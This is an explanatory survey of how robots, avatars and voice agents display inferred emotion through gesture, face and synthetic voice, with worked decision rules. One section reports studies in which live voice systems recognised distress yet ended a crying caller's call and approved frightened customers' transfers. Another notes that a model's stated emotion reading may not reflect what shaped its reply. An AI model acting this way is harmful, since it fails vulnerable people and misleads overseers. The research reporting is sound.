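Galatolo and Winkle add a "gesture head", a small network, to the end of the language model. Its input is the numbers that the model computes just before choosing its next word, and it can select only gestures that the robot has. It learns from examples in which a language model picked gestures by reasoning step by step, so it can imitate those choices without repeating the reasoning. Training takes a few minutes on ordinary hardware. On a small computer suitable for a robot, the gesture head slowed the model by less than a tenth of a word fragment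 per second. Because the system can run on such a computer, a robot in a clinic doesn't have to send patients' conversations to a distant server.

The researchers scored the gesture heads against the choices of a larger language model, not against people's judgements. They also tried the method on Furhat, a robot with an animated face, and noticed that it sometimes tried to smile and talk at once, which looked odd.

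Unlike the Tufts system, this approach doesn't require the gesture head to produce an emotion label such as "anger, 0.7", so designers have no label to correct, smooth or show to the user. If the robot grins at a grieving customer, they cannot easily tell whether the system inferred the wrong emotion or chose the wrong gesture. *Emo-H2A* (2026) similarly drives a robot's face directly from a language model's internal numbers. Such systems may respond faster and more fluently, but developers will probably still need a separate emotion detector to diagnose failures.

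### Showing emotion with the whole body

Several research groups now work with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 movable joints and no face. *PAMoR* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) controls the robot's movements through valence and arousal separately, so, unlike the Tufts robot, it does not conflate unpleasant emotion with slow movement.

One program calculates valence and arousal from a robot's posture and movement. For valence, it adds how widely the arms spread, how high the body stands and how far the trunk leans back. For arousal, it adds the speed and acceleration of the body's parts. The robot can then walk, wave or clap with any requested combination of valence and arousal. For example, a wave with low valence and high arousal is hunched and fast. The three valence measurements are weighted equally only by convention, because earlier research established which cues matter but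 not how much each one matters.

Twelve people watched videos of the robot and picked the emotion from a list of eight words. They chose the intended emotion 38% of the time, against 12.5% expected from guessing, and included it in their top three choices 84.5% of the time. The robot came close to the level of human actors, whose emotions observers in an earlier study recognised from their bodies 44% of the time under similar conditions. When viewers were wrong, they usually chose a similar emotion. Each video appeared next to a neutral version of the same action, which helped viewers but would not be available to someone talking to a robot.

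Pan and colleagues generated actions without speech. *SocialHumanoid* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds emotion to the movements that accompany talking. A language model writes the reply, and another program converts it to speech. A motion generator then produces whole-body movement from the audio and a chosen emotion label. To teach the generator clear differences between emotions, the researchers recorded four hours of performances by two professional actors.

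Ten people matched the movements generated by Yang and colleagues' system to the intended emotion 82.7% of the time without hearing the speech. This figure is not directly comparable with Pan and colleagues' 38%, because the tests differed. Pan and colleagues used the same few actions for every emotion and offered close alternatives such as "relaxed" and "content", while Yang and colleagues trained their generator on acted emotion and tested the movements before transferring them to the robot. On the robot, viewers rated the fit between body language and emotion 3.92 out of 5. Without the emotion label, the rating was still 3.64, so most of the apparent fit came from movement that simply went with the speech.

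An emotion can also be lost when a gesture is transferred to a robot. Pan and colleagues warn that transferring human movement to a robot changes the postures and speeds that convey emotion. For *Talk, Render, Act*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library of short gestures for the G1 robot from recordings of people, and human reviewers approved each one. When a recorded movement is too violent for the robot's joints, their program may shrink it or slow it down to protect the robot, which could also make an excited gesture look calmer. During a conversation, the planner picks a sequence of gestures that fits the expected length of the reply and leaves time to return to neutral, much as the Tufts spring does.

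Robots with simpler bodies can express less. Reachy Mini is a desktop robot with a mobile head, a rotating base, two antennae and no facial expressions. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people ten clips of it moving and making wordless sounds. Viewers named the intended emotion 30.5% of the time on average, but recognition ranged from 82% for anger and 55% for sadness to 1% for love and 0% for disgust. They were generally better at judging valence and arousal than at naming the emotion.

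A designer could reasonably drop the expressions that nobody recognises. Inferring 27 emotions from a customer's message is of little use if the robot can clearly show only four or five.

### Avatars with realistic faces

Avatars on a screen can move every part of the face and have no motors to protect. Tavus, a company that sells them, describes a system in which one model interprets the user's emotion and another draws the avatar's expressions. According to Think Intelligence's *The AI That Reads Your Face Before You Speak*, a newer Tavus model lets developers set an avatar to joy, sadness, anger or surprise. An avatar set to joy moves its cheeks and eyes as well as its mouth.

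Nuance Labs is trying to combine these steps. *Nuance Labs*, a page by South Park Commons, one of the company's backers, describes a single model meant to understand and express emotion in real time through speech, face and body. The company released a public preview of an avatar, Emma, on November 9, 2026. In *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) writes that the company reports more than a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in the first two weeks. She found Emma's smiles and head tilts slightly menacing. Hers is one person's reaction, and the number of conversations shows that people are curious but doesn't measure how accurately Emma reads or displays emotion. The companies' descriptions contain no test results.

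Independent evidence suggests that even a well-animated face does not always convey an emotion by itself. In *From Flat to Feeling* (2025), 70 people judged the emotions of animated avatars with and without sound. They could recognise sadness from the face alone, but their recognition of anger depended heavily on whether the voice and face agreed.

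## How is an inferred emotion turned into tone of voice?

The pharmacy's avatar has a voice as well as a face, and its reply "I'll trace your parcel" can sound concerned, bored or sarcastic. The speech synthesiser, which turns the written reply into sound, has to produce the tone the designers want.

### What emotion does to a voice

Emotion changes a speaker's pitch, loudness, pace, pause length and voice quality together. Pitch has an average level and a range, and a voice with a narrow range sounds flat. Voice quality is the texture of the sound, such as whether it is breathy, tense or trembling.

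No single vocal feature identifies an emotion. Sad speech tends to be quiet and slow, but so does tired speech. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), the open audio model Qwen2.5-Omni labelled a sad reading of a weather forecast "sleepy". Acted anger is usually fast and loud, and excitement can be too.

These features reveal more about arousal than about valence. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) had a synthesiser read the same sentences in a neutral voice and a frustrated one. A program that scores recordings for emotion rated the frustrated version higher on arousal in 76% of pairs, but its valence scores barely changed. Text reveals more about valence than about arousal. The best text model tested by Hu and Choi beat earlier systems on valence, but on arousal it reached a CCC of only 0.47, against 0.74 for a system trained on the acoustic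 features. So an agent has good reason to use both words and voice.

*Auditory Emotional Prosody Perception Using Pseudo‐Speech Stimuli in Native and Non‐Native Listeners* only partly supports Ekman's expectation that vocal expressions of emotion are universal. It concludes that anger and neutral speech may be recognisable across languages, but other emotions may not be. A company that has tuned its synthetic voice on English speakers should therefore test it again before using it in Korean.

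### Four ways to control a synthetic voice

The most exact method is to set the features by number. Google's synthesiser, for example, accepts SSML, a markup language in which the designer specifies loudness, pace and pitch. The pharmacy could slow the avatar's apology to 90% of normal speed and lower it by two semitones, the distance between neighbouring piano keys being one. Moving a pitch *f* by *n* semitones gives

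*f*(new) = *f* × 2^(*n*/12)

so a voice centred on 200 hertz would drop to about 178. The designer knows exactly what will change, but also has to know which numbers sound concerned. *I Know You're Listening* (2025), a study of robot voices, avoided guessing by using the average loudness, pace and pitch of people recorded in different ambiances. None of these three settings controls voice quality, so they can't make a voice tremble.

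The designer can put an emotion tag, such as "concerned", in brackets before a sentence, and the synthesiser sets the tone of voice to match. A language model can easily add these tags while it writes the reply. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a caller's lines with such tags, and an ElevenLabs synthesiser spoke them.

A written style instruction allows finer shades of tone. Luo and Salam's team asked for a "strongly frustrated and impatient" voice. The pharmacy might ask for "concerned but unhurried, like a pharmacist who has fixed this problem before". The designer gives up exact control, since the synthesiser may render the same instruction differently from one voice or sentence to the next.

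The last method is to give the synthesiser a reference recording to imitate. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a system that needs only three seconds of speech. It divides the recording into 12.5 frames per second and represents each frame by 37 numbers, one mainly for what the person says and 36 for how it sounds, so three seconds become about 1,400 numbers. The system places these before the new text and generates new frames to match, which a decoder turns into sound. A recording can convey a manner of speaking that is hard to describe in words, but the company needs a suitable one for every emotion it wants the agent to show.

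An emotion label can select a voice setting, tag, instruction or recording. The designers store one for each emotion the agent displays, and when the software infers that the user is angry, it looks up the one for calm concern.

### Do listeners recognise the intended emotion?

Luo and colleagues tested their synthetic voices on ten listeners, who heard 100 excerpts of up to 15 seconds and judged each one neutral or frustrated. The listeners were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They heard frustration in 56% of the frustrated excerpts, but also in 25% of the neutral ones.

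The instruction was for strong frustration, but listeners rated the frustrated voice only 0.73 points more frustrated than the neutral one on a five-point scale, so a designer who asks for strong emotion may get only a slight effect. The material probably made the task harder, because the synthesiser was reading out text such as science and mathematics questions, which give a speaker little to be frustrated about.

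Listeners did much better with more dramatic speech. Bartelds and colleagues played five people a crying voice, a frightened one and a sarcastic one, and all five recognised all three. But they also heard one of these emotions in 4 of 15 judgements of the matching calm or sincere clips. This test used only three pairs of clips. Both teams also named the emotion in the question, which makes it easier to hear than it would be unprompted.

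Developers often report ratings instead. In the *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026), listeners rated how accurately and convincingly a voice conveyed its target emotion. Luna-TTS averaged 3.90 out of 5, and ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 averaged 3.82. The comparison comes from Luna's own developers. Each average also covers only the emotions that system supports, so leaving out the hard ones could raise a system's score. A high rating doesn't show that listeners would have recognised the emotion without being told what it was.

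Software can predict such ratings fairly well. For *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) invited teams to predict how listeners had rated emotional speech from 13 synthesisers. The best predictions of how well the speech matched the intended emotion had a rank correlation of nearly 0.8 with the listeners' ratings. A company could use a program like this to find its worst recordings, but it would still need human listeners. Most teams' programs predicted "neutral" too often. In Luo and colleagues' study, emotion2vec, a widely used emotion recogniser, likewise labelled 82% of the frustrated clips "neutral".

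### Pipelines and native audio models

Suppose the woman telephones the pharmacy instead of typing. In a pipeline, one program transcribes her speech, another infers an emotion from the transcript, a language model writes the reply, and a synthesiser speaks it in the style the designers paired with that emotion. If the voice sounds cheerful when she is frightened, staff can check which emotion the second program inferred. If it was "joy", the inference was wrong, but if it was "fear", the fault lies in the style paired with fear or in the synthesiser.

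But the transcript leaves out her prosody, so such a system cannot respond to her voice, as Bartelds and colleagues point out.

Designers can restore some of the prosody while keeping the readable steps. Hu and Choi did this with written descriptions of the speaker's volume, pitch and pace, each graded from "very low" to "very high". The descriptions raised the smaller models' F1 for naming emotions by about 3.5 points out of 100, but hardly helped the largest model. Designers can also run a separate program that recognises emotion from the sound and add its label to the transcript.

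A native audio model infers emotion and expresses it within the same network. It can reply faster and could in principle respond to a tremble in the user's voice that no label describes. However, staff have no label to check when the model's voice sounds wrong. They could prompt the model to name the emotion it detects, but its output may not match what shaped the reply. Bartelds and colleagues found large mismatches of this kind.

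### Google's affective dialog setting

Google offers native audio models through its Live API, a service for building live voice agents. The *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting called affective dialog, which lets Google's Gemini models adapt their response style to the user's expression and tone. Developers turn it on by setting one value to "true".

The switch offers much less control than a pipeline. The pharmacy can't set it to answer anger with calm concern, or choose how strong the concern should sound, and it returns no emotion label. The developer can request a transcript of both sides of the conversation, but that wouldn't show whether a reply with sympathetic words also sounded sympathetic.

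The setting may soon disappear. In early December 2026, Google's *Configure Gemini capabilities* stated that only the native audio version of Gemini 2.5 Flash requires it and that it does not apply to the newer Gemini 3.8 Live. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists 13 December 2026 as the older model's discontinuation date.

Google has not made clear what replaces affective dialog. Its instructions say that Gemini 3.8 Live includes proactive audio, which lets the model stay silent when a remark is not relevant, but they don't say the same of affective dialog. The new model may adapt to tone automatically, in which case developers can no longer turn this off. A developer who depends on the feature should test whether the new model behaves like the old one.

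### Models that hear speech but follow the words

A native audio model receives the prosody but may not use it. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this, called LISTEN, with four conditions. In the first, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. In the second, the words and the voice express the same emotion. In the third, they conflict, as in sarcasm. The fourth has only wordless sounds, such as laughs and sighs.

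The models had to pick the speaker's emotion from a list. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall average, identified the emotion correctly from the audio alone. The last column shows the score from always choosing the most common emotion.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 37.6% | 26.5% |
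| Words and voice conflict | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7% | 32.6% |

The 34.9% accuracy is well above the 12.5% expected from random guessing, so the model got some information from the voice. But it was wrong about two-thirds of the time, and it often answered "neutral" when the words were neutral. When the words and voice conflicted, it mostly chose "ridicule" or "frustration". This suggests that it detected the sarcasm but could not identify the emotion behind it.

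Neutral words do not fully explain the model's errors, because it did worst on laughs and sighs, which contain no words, and again tended to answer "neutral". Adding a transcript to the neutral sentences raised its score to 41.7%, but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score from 34.0% to 19.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that audio models give more weight to words because developers usually build them by adapting text models.

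### Have newer models improved?

Newer models may be somewhat better at recognising acted emotion. Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *VocalAffectBench*, tested six systems on 280 recordings in which people read the same scripts with different emotions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, choosing the right one of seven labels 44.3% of the time. To compare this with LISTEN, one can work out how far each score gets from guessing to perfection:

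(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 0.26 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on neutral sentences in LISTEN and 0.35 for Gemini 3.5 Flash here. The improvement is uncertain because the recordings differ and a reviewer had removed those with unclear emotion.

The systems recognised only 15% of the frightened recordings on average, and most often labelled them "neutral". A "fearful" label was right 78% of the time, but a "neutral" label only 24% of the time. The pharmacy should therefore take a "fearful" label seriously but not rely much on "neutral" to rule out fear. The 78% and 24% figures depend on the test's equal mix of emotions. In ordinary calls, where most speech is neutral, "neutral" would be right more often and "fearful" less often.

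Models are still very poor at detecting mild emotion. Luo and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the voices that their listeners had judged. When the words were neutral, every model missed the frustration in at least 96.9% of the frustrated clips. Seven of the eight detected strong acted anger, in 73% to 100% of clips. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B detected 73% of the anger, after scoring 34.0% on LISTEN's neutral sentences, but this test was easier than LISTEN because the models had to choose only between "neutral" and "frustrated".

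The models reacted far more to words than to tone of voice. When the voice was neutral but the wording was frustrated, they labelled the voice frustrated in 40% to 75% of clips, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the words.

Some of the missing information does get into the models. Luo and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the two open models to distinguish the frustrated clip of each pair from the neutral one. In the part of each model that processes sound, the probes were right 67% and 69% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 61% and 54% by the point where the models produce an answer, and the 54% could be chance. Developers may be able to fix this with training. *SpeechSense* (2026) reports that training on clips in which only the voice conveys the speaker's attitude raised audio models' accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

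A model may also detect an emotion without acting on it. Bartelds and colleagues gave four live voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the role of an emergency dispatcher calling back a person whose call had dropped. The caller was crying but insisted nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five attempts. In another scenario, a bank customer authorised an $8,400 transfer in a frightened voice, and the systems approved it 19 times out of 20.

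But when the researchers asked whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened, three of the four systems said yes far more often for these voices than for calm ones, so the problem lay in how the systems decided what to do. Telling them not to rely on the words alone when the voice signalled distress led them to escalate 15 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice, though they also stopped approving one in five of those requested in a calm voice. With the same instruction, the systems mentioned the crying caller's distress more often but still ended 19 of the 20 calls.

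Each scenario used one opening recording per voice, so we can't use these results to estimate how often such failures occur in real calls. But they do show that a company can't confirm its agent will respond properly to fear just by testing whether the agent recognises it.

### Giving the agent the speaker's tone

Jeong, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Mood Behind Words*, tried the more transparent approach of adding an emotion label to a pipeline. Thirty Korean undergraduates wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to an avatar whose replies came from GPT-4.1. They acted happy, sad or angry while speaking 12 scripted sentences, most of them neutral, such as "It is supposed to rain heavily tomorrow". Every student tried two versions of the system. In one, a program analysed the sound of each sentence and put a label such as "[Angry]" before the transcript, and the prompt told the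 agent to respond to the label. In the other, the agent received only the transcript.

The students rated most aspects of the conversation on seven-point scales:

| Measure | With emotion label | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to emotion | 5.89 | 4.64 |
| Quality of dialogue | 5.44 | 4.63 |
| Rapport | 4.80 | 3.81 |
| Human-likeness | 4.53 | 3.75 |
| Interest and enjoyment | 5.66 | 5.89 |

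All five differences were statistically significant, and 28 of the 30 students said they would prefer the version with the label. But the students found the other version slightly more enjoyable and attractive.

The study probably makes the approach look more reliable than it would be in practice. The program was given the emotion each student was supposed to be acting. It only checked whether its probability for that emotion exceeded 0.25, and otherwise returned "neutral". It could therefore mislabel an angry student as neutral, but never as happy. Even with this help, it detected only 19% of the acted anger, compared with 92% of the happiness and 95% of the sadness. Jeong and colleagues suggest that it missed so much anger because it was trained on English speech, and anger sounds different in Korean.

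The comparison also rather favoured the label. The transcript-only agent was prompted to show empathy only if the words themselves conveyed emotion, so it had little chance to seem caring when a student mentioned the rain. A version that responded warmly to everyone would have been a harder test. The pipeline also took about three seconds to reply, a long pause in a spoken conversation.

Both versions of the avatar used the same voice settings, so the label changed what the avatar said but not how it was meant to sound. The students' preference is good evidence that an agent can choose better words when it knows the speaker's tone. To find out whether the agent's own tone helps, researchers would have to change its voice while keeping its words the same.

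## When should an agent show the emotion it has inferred?

The woman has complained about her late pills, and the pharmacy's software has returned "anger, 0.7". The avatar could mirror her by frowning and saying it is furious too. It could give a reactive display, as the designers intended, and look calmly concerned. It could ask a question, for example whether she has enough pills for today. It could keep its usual face and voice and change only the content of its reply, perhaps by tracing the parcel first. Or it could ignore the estimate and stay neutral.

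Whether an agent should show the emotion it has inferred depends on how likely the display is to be right, how much a right one would help, and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The case for each option

Researchers who build virtual agents call mirroring a user's emotion *parallel empathy* and reacting to it *reactive empathy*. *Modeling and evaluating empathy in embodied companion agents* (McQuiggan and Lester, 2007) describes CARE, a system that learns from human behavior how a companion agent should respond empathetically. In the sessions CARE learned from, one person directed characters through a series of tasks while another controlled the emotions of the characters' companions.

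McQuiggan, Robison and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Parallel and Reactive Empathy in Virtual Agents*, used CARE to study both kinds of empathy. They recruited 35 students for Crystal Island, a game about tracking down the source of a disease. Each time a student approached one of six characters, the character asked how they felt and offered ten emotions to choose from. Some characters claimed to feel the same ("I feel frustrated by this as well"), and others offered encouragement ("I really feel that you can get it!"). The student then rated how much the response had helped, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot).

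The students reported their own emotions, so the characters did not have to infer them. Neither kind of empathy was clearly better. Reactive responses made up 52% of those with the top rating and 50% of those rated 3 or 4, so the two kinds did about equally well if the characters used them about equally often. Roughly half of the responses were rated only 1 or 2. McQuiggan and colleagues doubt that switching to the other kind of empathy would have improved these ratings. They suggest that a frustrated or confused student might have preferred a hint.

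A program trained on the well-rated responses could distinguish parallel from reactive ones with up to 98% accuracy. It may have done this mostly by identifying which character was talking, since each character seems to have always given the same type of response, and the program's input included where the student had been and whom they had met. The high accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that each situation calls for a particular kind of empathy.

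One advantage of mirroring is that people recognise it easily. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes M-Path, an animated agent that seemed to share a person's emotion when it used facial expressions alone. Adding words made no significant difference. But mirroring a negative emotion is risky. A frown can mean "I'm angry on your behalf" or "I'm angry with you", and a frightened avatar might convince a customer that she has reason to be afraid.

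A reactive display can improve how the person feels. Lim and Yalçin report that users of MAX, an animated opponent in a game, felt less negative after it answered their frustration with a calming gesture. But they found it odd when MAX cheered their wins, since it was supposed to be competing with them. A display that suits a friend may not suit an opponent, or an avatar like the pharmacy's, which represents the company that let the woman down.

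An agent that stays neutral avoids showing the wrong emotion, but users may dislike it. A version of MAX that showed no emotion irritated users most. Lim and Yalçin also describe a virtual health counsellor that adapted its words and expressions to the user, and people strongly preferred it to a neutral one. Since both changed together, we don't know how much the expressions contributed.

A constantly pleasant manner may be better than a flat or changing one. In *EmojiVoice* (2025), people who watched a conversation with a robot helper had a worse social impression of its neutral voice than of two more expressive ones, and agreed that the neutral voice sounded tired. Their favourite was the voice that stayed pleasant throughout, which they significantly preferred to the one whose emotion varied. The set-up required the varying voice to use each of its emotions at least once, so it may have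 shown some that did not suit the conversation. Even so, a constantly pleasant voice does not require the agent to infer emotion, so designers should test emotional displays against it as well as against a flat voice.

Changing only the content of the reply is the least conspicuous way to use an estimate. If the assistant infers anger, it can skip its cheerful greeting and go straight to the parcel. If the estimate is wrong, the customer only gets a brisk reply. Asking customers how they feel takes an extra turn but replaces the guess with their own answer. In the experiment with couples, asking worked much better than imagining the other person's view.

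### What happens when the display is wrong?

Cramer and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*, showed 133 people videos of a robot responding to a person in a good or bad situation. The robot's response matched the person's feelings, was neutral, or did not match them. Each viewer saw one of the six combinations, so each combination had only about 22 viewers. Viewers trusted the robot less when its response did not match the person's feelings.

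However, when the person was in a bad situation, viewers rated the robot as more empathic if it responded as though things were going well. The questions, listed in full in Cramer's *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (2010), may explain this. Viewers rated the robot's empathy partly by whether it "tried to keep the person in the movie from worrying", and cheerfulness may look like an attempt to do that. The trust questions included whether the robot was reliable and capable, so a viewer could find it kind but bad at its job. A company that only asks customers whether its agent seems caring could fail to notice that the agent misreads them.

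In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*, Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023) recruited 47 people to talk face to face with the robot Furhat, and analysed the answers of 43. The participants sorted emotive pictures from least to most positive while discussing them with the robot. GPT-3.5 used the last two turns of the conversation to choose an emotion for the robot to show. Everyone played three games. Furhat's face matched the model's choice in one game and stayed neutral in another. In the remaining game, it smiled when the model had chosen a negative emotion and looked sad when the model had chosen a positive one.

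Asked which game they liked most, 23 people chose the one with the matching face, 15 the one with the neutral face and 3 the one with the mismatched face. Compared with the neutral face, the mismatched face left a worse impression of the conversation, but the matching face did not leave a significantly better one. The matching face did make the robot seem more human-like and better at understanding emotion.

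People also sorted the pictures more accurately with the matching face. Mishra and colleagues conclude that fitting expressions improve performance, but the face may simply have given people a hint, because they had to judge how positive each picture was and the robot smiled or looked sad while discussing it.

*Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* leaves out the null result for overall impression. It summarises a dialogue study with Furhat, evidently this one, as finding that fitting expressions left a more positive impression than neutral ones. A designer who read only that summary would think that showing emotion had a clearer advantage over a neutral face than the study found.

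The effects of a robot's face are probably smaller in ordinary use than in this experiment, because Mishra and colleagues set Furhat's expressions to their maximum strength and asked people to watch the robot more than the pictures. The robot showed its own supposed reaction to the pictures, not the person's feelings.

In both experiments, the wrong displays were cheerful when they should have been sad, or the reverse. Neither tested subtler errors, such as mistaking fear for anger, which agents probably make more often. People may not notice these errors, because they interpret a face in light of the situation. *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* cites work by Carroll and colleagues in which people tended to see fear in an apparently angry face when the situation was frightening. The paper recommends aiming for a range of expressions that people find appropriate,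 instead of a single correct one. This is sensible, since few people would object to an avatar that looked slightly too worried.

### When words, face, voice and gesture disagree

An agent can infer the right emotion and still get one part of the display wrong. In people, the muscles that produce a smile also change the sound of the voice, according to *Smiling in the face and voice of avatars and robots*. An agent's face and voice often come from separate programs, so an avatar can easily say "I'm so sorry" with a worried face and a cheerful voice.

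People find it hard to ignore an emotional cue that conflicts with the others. De Gelder and Vroomen asked people to judge whether a face looked happy or sad and to ignore a sentence they heard at the same time. The speaker's tone still influenced their answers.

Tsiourti and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Integration of Emotional Signals from Voice, Body, and Context*, tested conflicting emotional signals with Pepper, a humanoid robot. People watched happy, sad and surprising film clips alongside it. Sometimes Pepper's voice and posture both suited the clip, sometimes neither did, and sometimes they contradicted each other, as when a happy voice came with a sad posture. The mismatches made the robot seem unintelligent or incapable of empathy, and people found it much less likeable and believable.

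There is less evidence that adding a well-matched gesture helps. In *The Role of Coherent Robot Behavior and Embodiment in Emotion Perception*, Fiorini, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2024) showed 60 emotive pictures to three groups of 20 people. One group saw them on the tablet of a Pepper robot that moved and spoke to suit each picture, another on the tablet of a motionless Pepper, and the third on an ordinary computer. The group with the moving robot rated their feelings significantly differently from the computer group in valence, arousal and dominance. But the computer group had no robot at all, so we can't attribute the difference to the gestures alone.

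Some mismatches are harmless. Fiorini and colleagues cite work by Rossi and colleagues on how a robot's ill-fitting behaviour can seem funny. That might suit a robot built to entertain, but it is unlikely to amuse a woman who is without her heart pills. If the pharmacy can't make the avatar's voice sound as concerned as its face looks, it would probably do better to make the face look less concerned.

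### Why a wrong display can cost more than a wrong label

A wrong emotion label may harm nobody if the software discards it after one reply. But once the agent shows that emotion in gesture or voice, the customer and anyone nearby notice the mistake.

Suppose the pharmacy puts a robot on its counter. A man collecting vitamins makes a dry joke, the software wrongly infers sadness, and the robot lowers its head and speaks softly. People in the queue may conclude that he has had bad news, and they may not dismiss the gesture as a malfunction. When the Tufts robot moved at random, 41% of viewers still thought its movements were connected to the speech. Staff can quickly correct the label, but the robot has no gesture for retracting what it did, and an apology would draw more attention to the man.

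Showing an inferred emotion can influence how a person understands their own feelings. In one experiment in Cramer's thesis, a system sent messages to people who were searching a building for containers. One version added remarks such as "You appear worried about finishing" and "You must be pleased". Someone who isn't worried has to contradict the first remark or let it stand, and someone who is unsure may come to believe it. Words can express doubt, as in "This might worry you", another of the system's lines, but a robot can't show by drooping its shoulders that it is only guessing.

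A hidden label can be worse than a display in one respect, because the person can't see it and object. If a company stores "hostile" in a customer's record, staff may treat her coldly for months without her knowing why. So the argument that displays do more harm than hidden labels holds mainly for labels that the system uses briefly and then deletes.

### Displaying a patient's emotion to a carer

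The Tufts robot makes these problems more serious because it displays the emotion of a person with Parkinson's disease to a carer. If the robot droops while the patient tells a cheerful story, the carer may believe the gesture, and the patient's stiff face and flat voice make it hard for him to contradict it. He may not even see the gesture if he is looking at the carer. Valenti and colleagues describe no way for him to correct or stop a gesture.

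The robot is there because carers misjudge the patient's feelings, so a carer who doubts a gesture can't reliably tell whether it is wrong, and only the patient can correct it. The system could show him each estimate privately and wait for his approval, but that would delay gestures that already lag behind his words. A button that returns the robot to neutral would be more practical. Carers would also need to know that each gesture is a guess, and to ask him when one surprises them.

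A patient who lets a robot listen to him has not necessarily agreed to let it act out his feelings. Consent also has to account for who is present, since he may be glad for his wife to see his feelings but not his doctor or his son, and for the chance that he changes his mind during a conversation. If he says that his wife does her best with the cooking and the robot slumps, it has either revealed a complaint he chose not to make or invented one. To give informed consent, he also needs to know how often the robot shows the wrong emotion, which Valenti and colleagues do not report.

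In their own test, the researchers used an actor because they did not want to burden a vulnerable person or expose a patient to stigma. Their wider project includes a clinical trial with patients and carers, which would be a good place to test a stop button and different forms of consent. They also envisage a version that monitors emotions in a conversation between any two people and gives immediate feedback. Both people would need to consent, and it would help less because most people's faces and voices already convey much of what they feel.

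There is still a good case for the original robot, which could be wrong sometimes and still mislead carers less than the disease does.

### How sure should the agent be?

A designer can weigh benefits against costs with a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a display is right, *B* the benefit if it is right, and *C* the cost if it is wrong. If staying neutral counts as 0, the expected value of the display is

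*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above 0 only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If showing the wrong emotion does as much harm as showing the right one does good, the threshold for showing it is 0.5. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 0.75, and the pharmacy's "anger, 0.7" falls just short.

In the comparison with authors' own labels, the language models' precision averaged 0.38. At that precision, if *B* and *C* are both 1, the expected value of displaying an emotion is 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24, so the agent should stay neutral. Displaying would be worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake were less than about 0.61 times the benefit of a success. Since 0.38 is an average over many emotions, the designer should apply the rule to each emotion separately. For example, displaying gratitude, which people often express outright, might be worthwhile even if displaying nervousness is not.

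The *p* in the rule is the probability that the display suits the customer, which can be higher than the probability of any single label. Suppose the software gives anger a probability of 0.5, fear 0.3 and amusement 0.2. An angry face has a 0.5 chance of matching the customer's emotion. Calm concern suits both anger and fear, so it has a 0.8 chance of being suitable, which passes a threshold of 0.75. This is probably the best argument for reactive displays, because they can be right even when the most likely label is wrong.

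Staying neutral can do harm, so it doesn't always score 0. If that harm is *N*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *N*) / (*B* + *C*). With *B* = 1, *C* = 3 and *N* = 1, it drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The lower threshold suits the Parkinson's robot, because the patient's face misleads carers whenever the robot does nothing.

Nobody has measured *B* and *C* for a pharmacy, but the experiment by Mishra and colleagues allows a rough estimate for a robot's face. In the table, *B* is how much better the matching face did than the neutral one, and *C* is how much worse the mismatched face did than the neutral one. Both are the reported test statistics multiplied by their standard errors.

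| Measure | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive impression (9-point scale) | 0.30* | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Human-likeness (9-point scale) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Sorting score (out of 5) | 0.59 | 0.25* | 0.30 |
| Understanding of emotion (9-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.32* | 0.24 |

*Not statistically significant.

The threshold depends heavily on what the designer wants. A robot meant to seem lifelike could show emotion on fairly weak evidence, but one meant to leave people feeling good about the conversation would need to be right more than two-thirds of the time. These figures are imprecise, partly because the analysis treated each person's ratings on similar questions as independent. *C* would presumably be larger relative to *B* in a pharmacy, where a wrong display could upset a frightened patient.

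The rule also fails if the probabilities are not calibrated. Suppose *B* = 1 and *C* = 3, and the software reports 0.8 when it is right only half the time. The designer expects to gain an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from each display but loses an average of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Smoothing the estimates over several messages doesn't remove consistent overconfidence. The designer can correct the probabilities using labelled messages, but the labels should come from the people whose emotions the agent will display.

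Asking gives the agent another option. Let *A* be the cost of a question in time and annoyance, and assume that the person answers accurately. The agent can then choose the right display and gain *B* − *A*. If *A* is less than *B*, asking is better than displaying the emotion immediately when

*p* < 1 − *A* / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 1, *C* = 3 and *A* = 0.4, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If *A* is greater than *B*, the agent should not ask just to improve its display.

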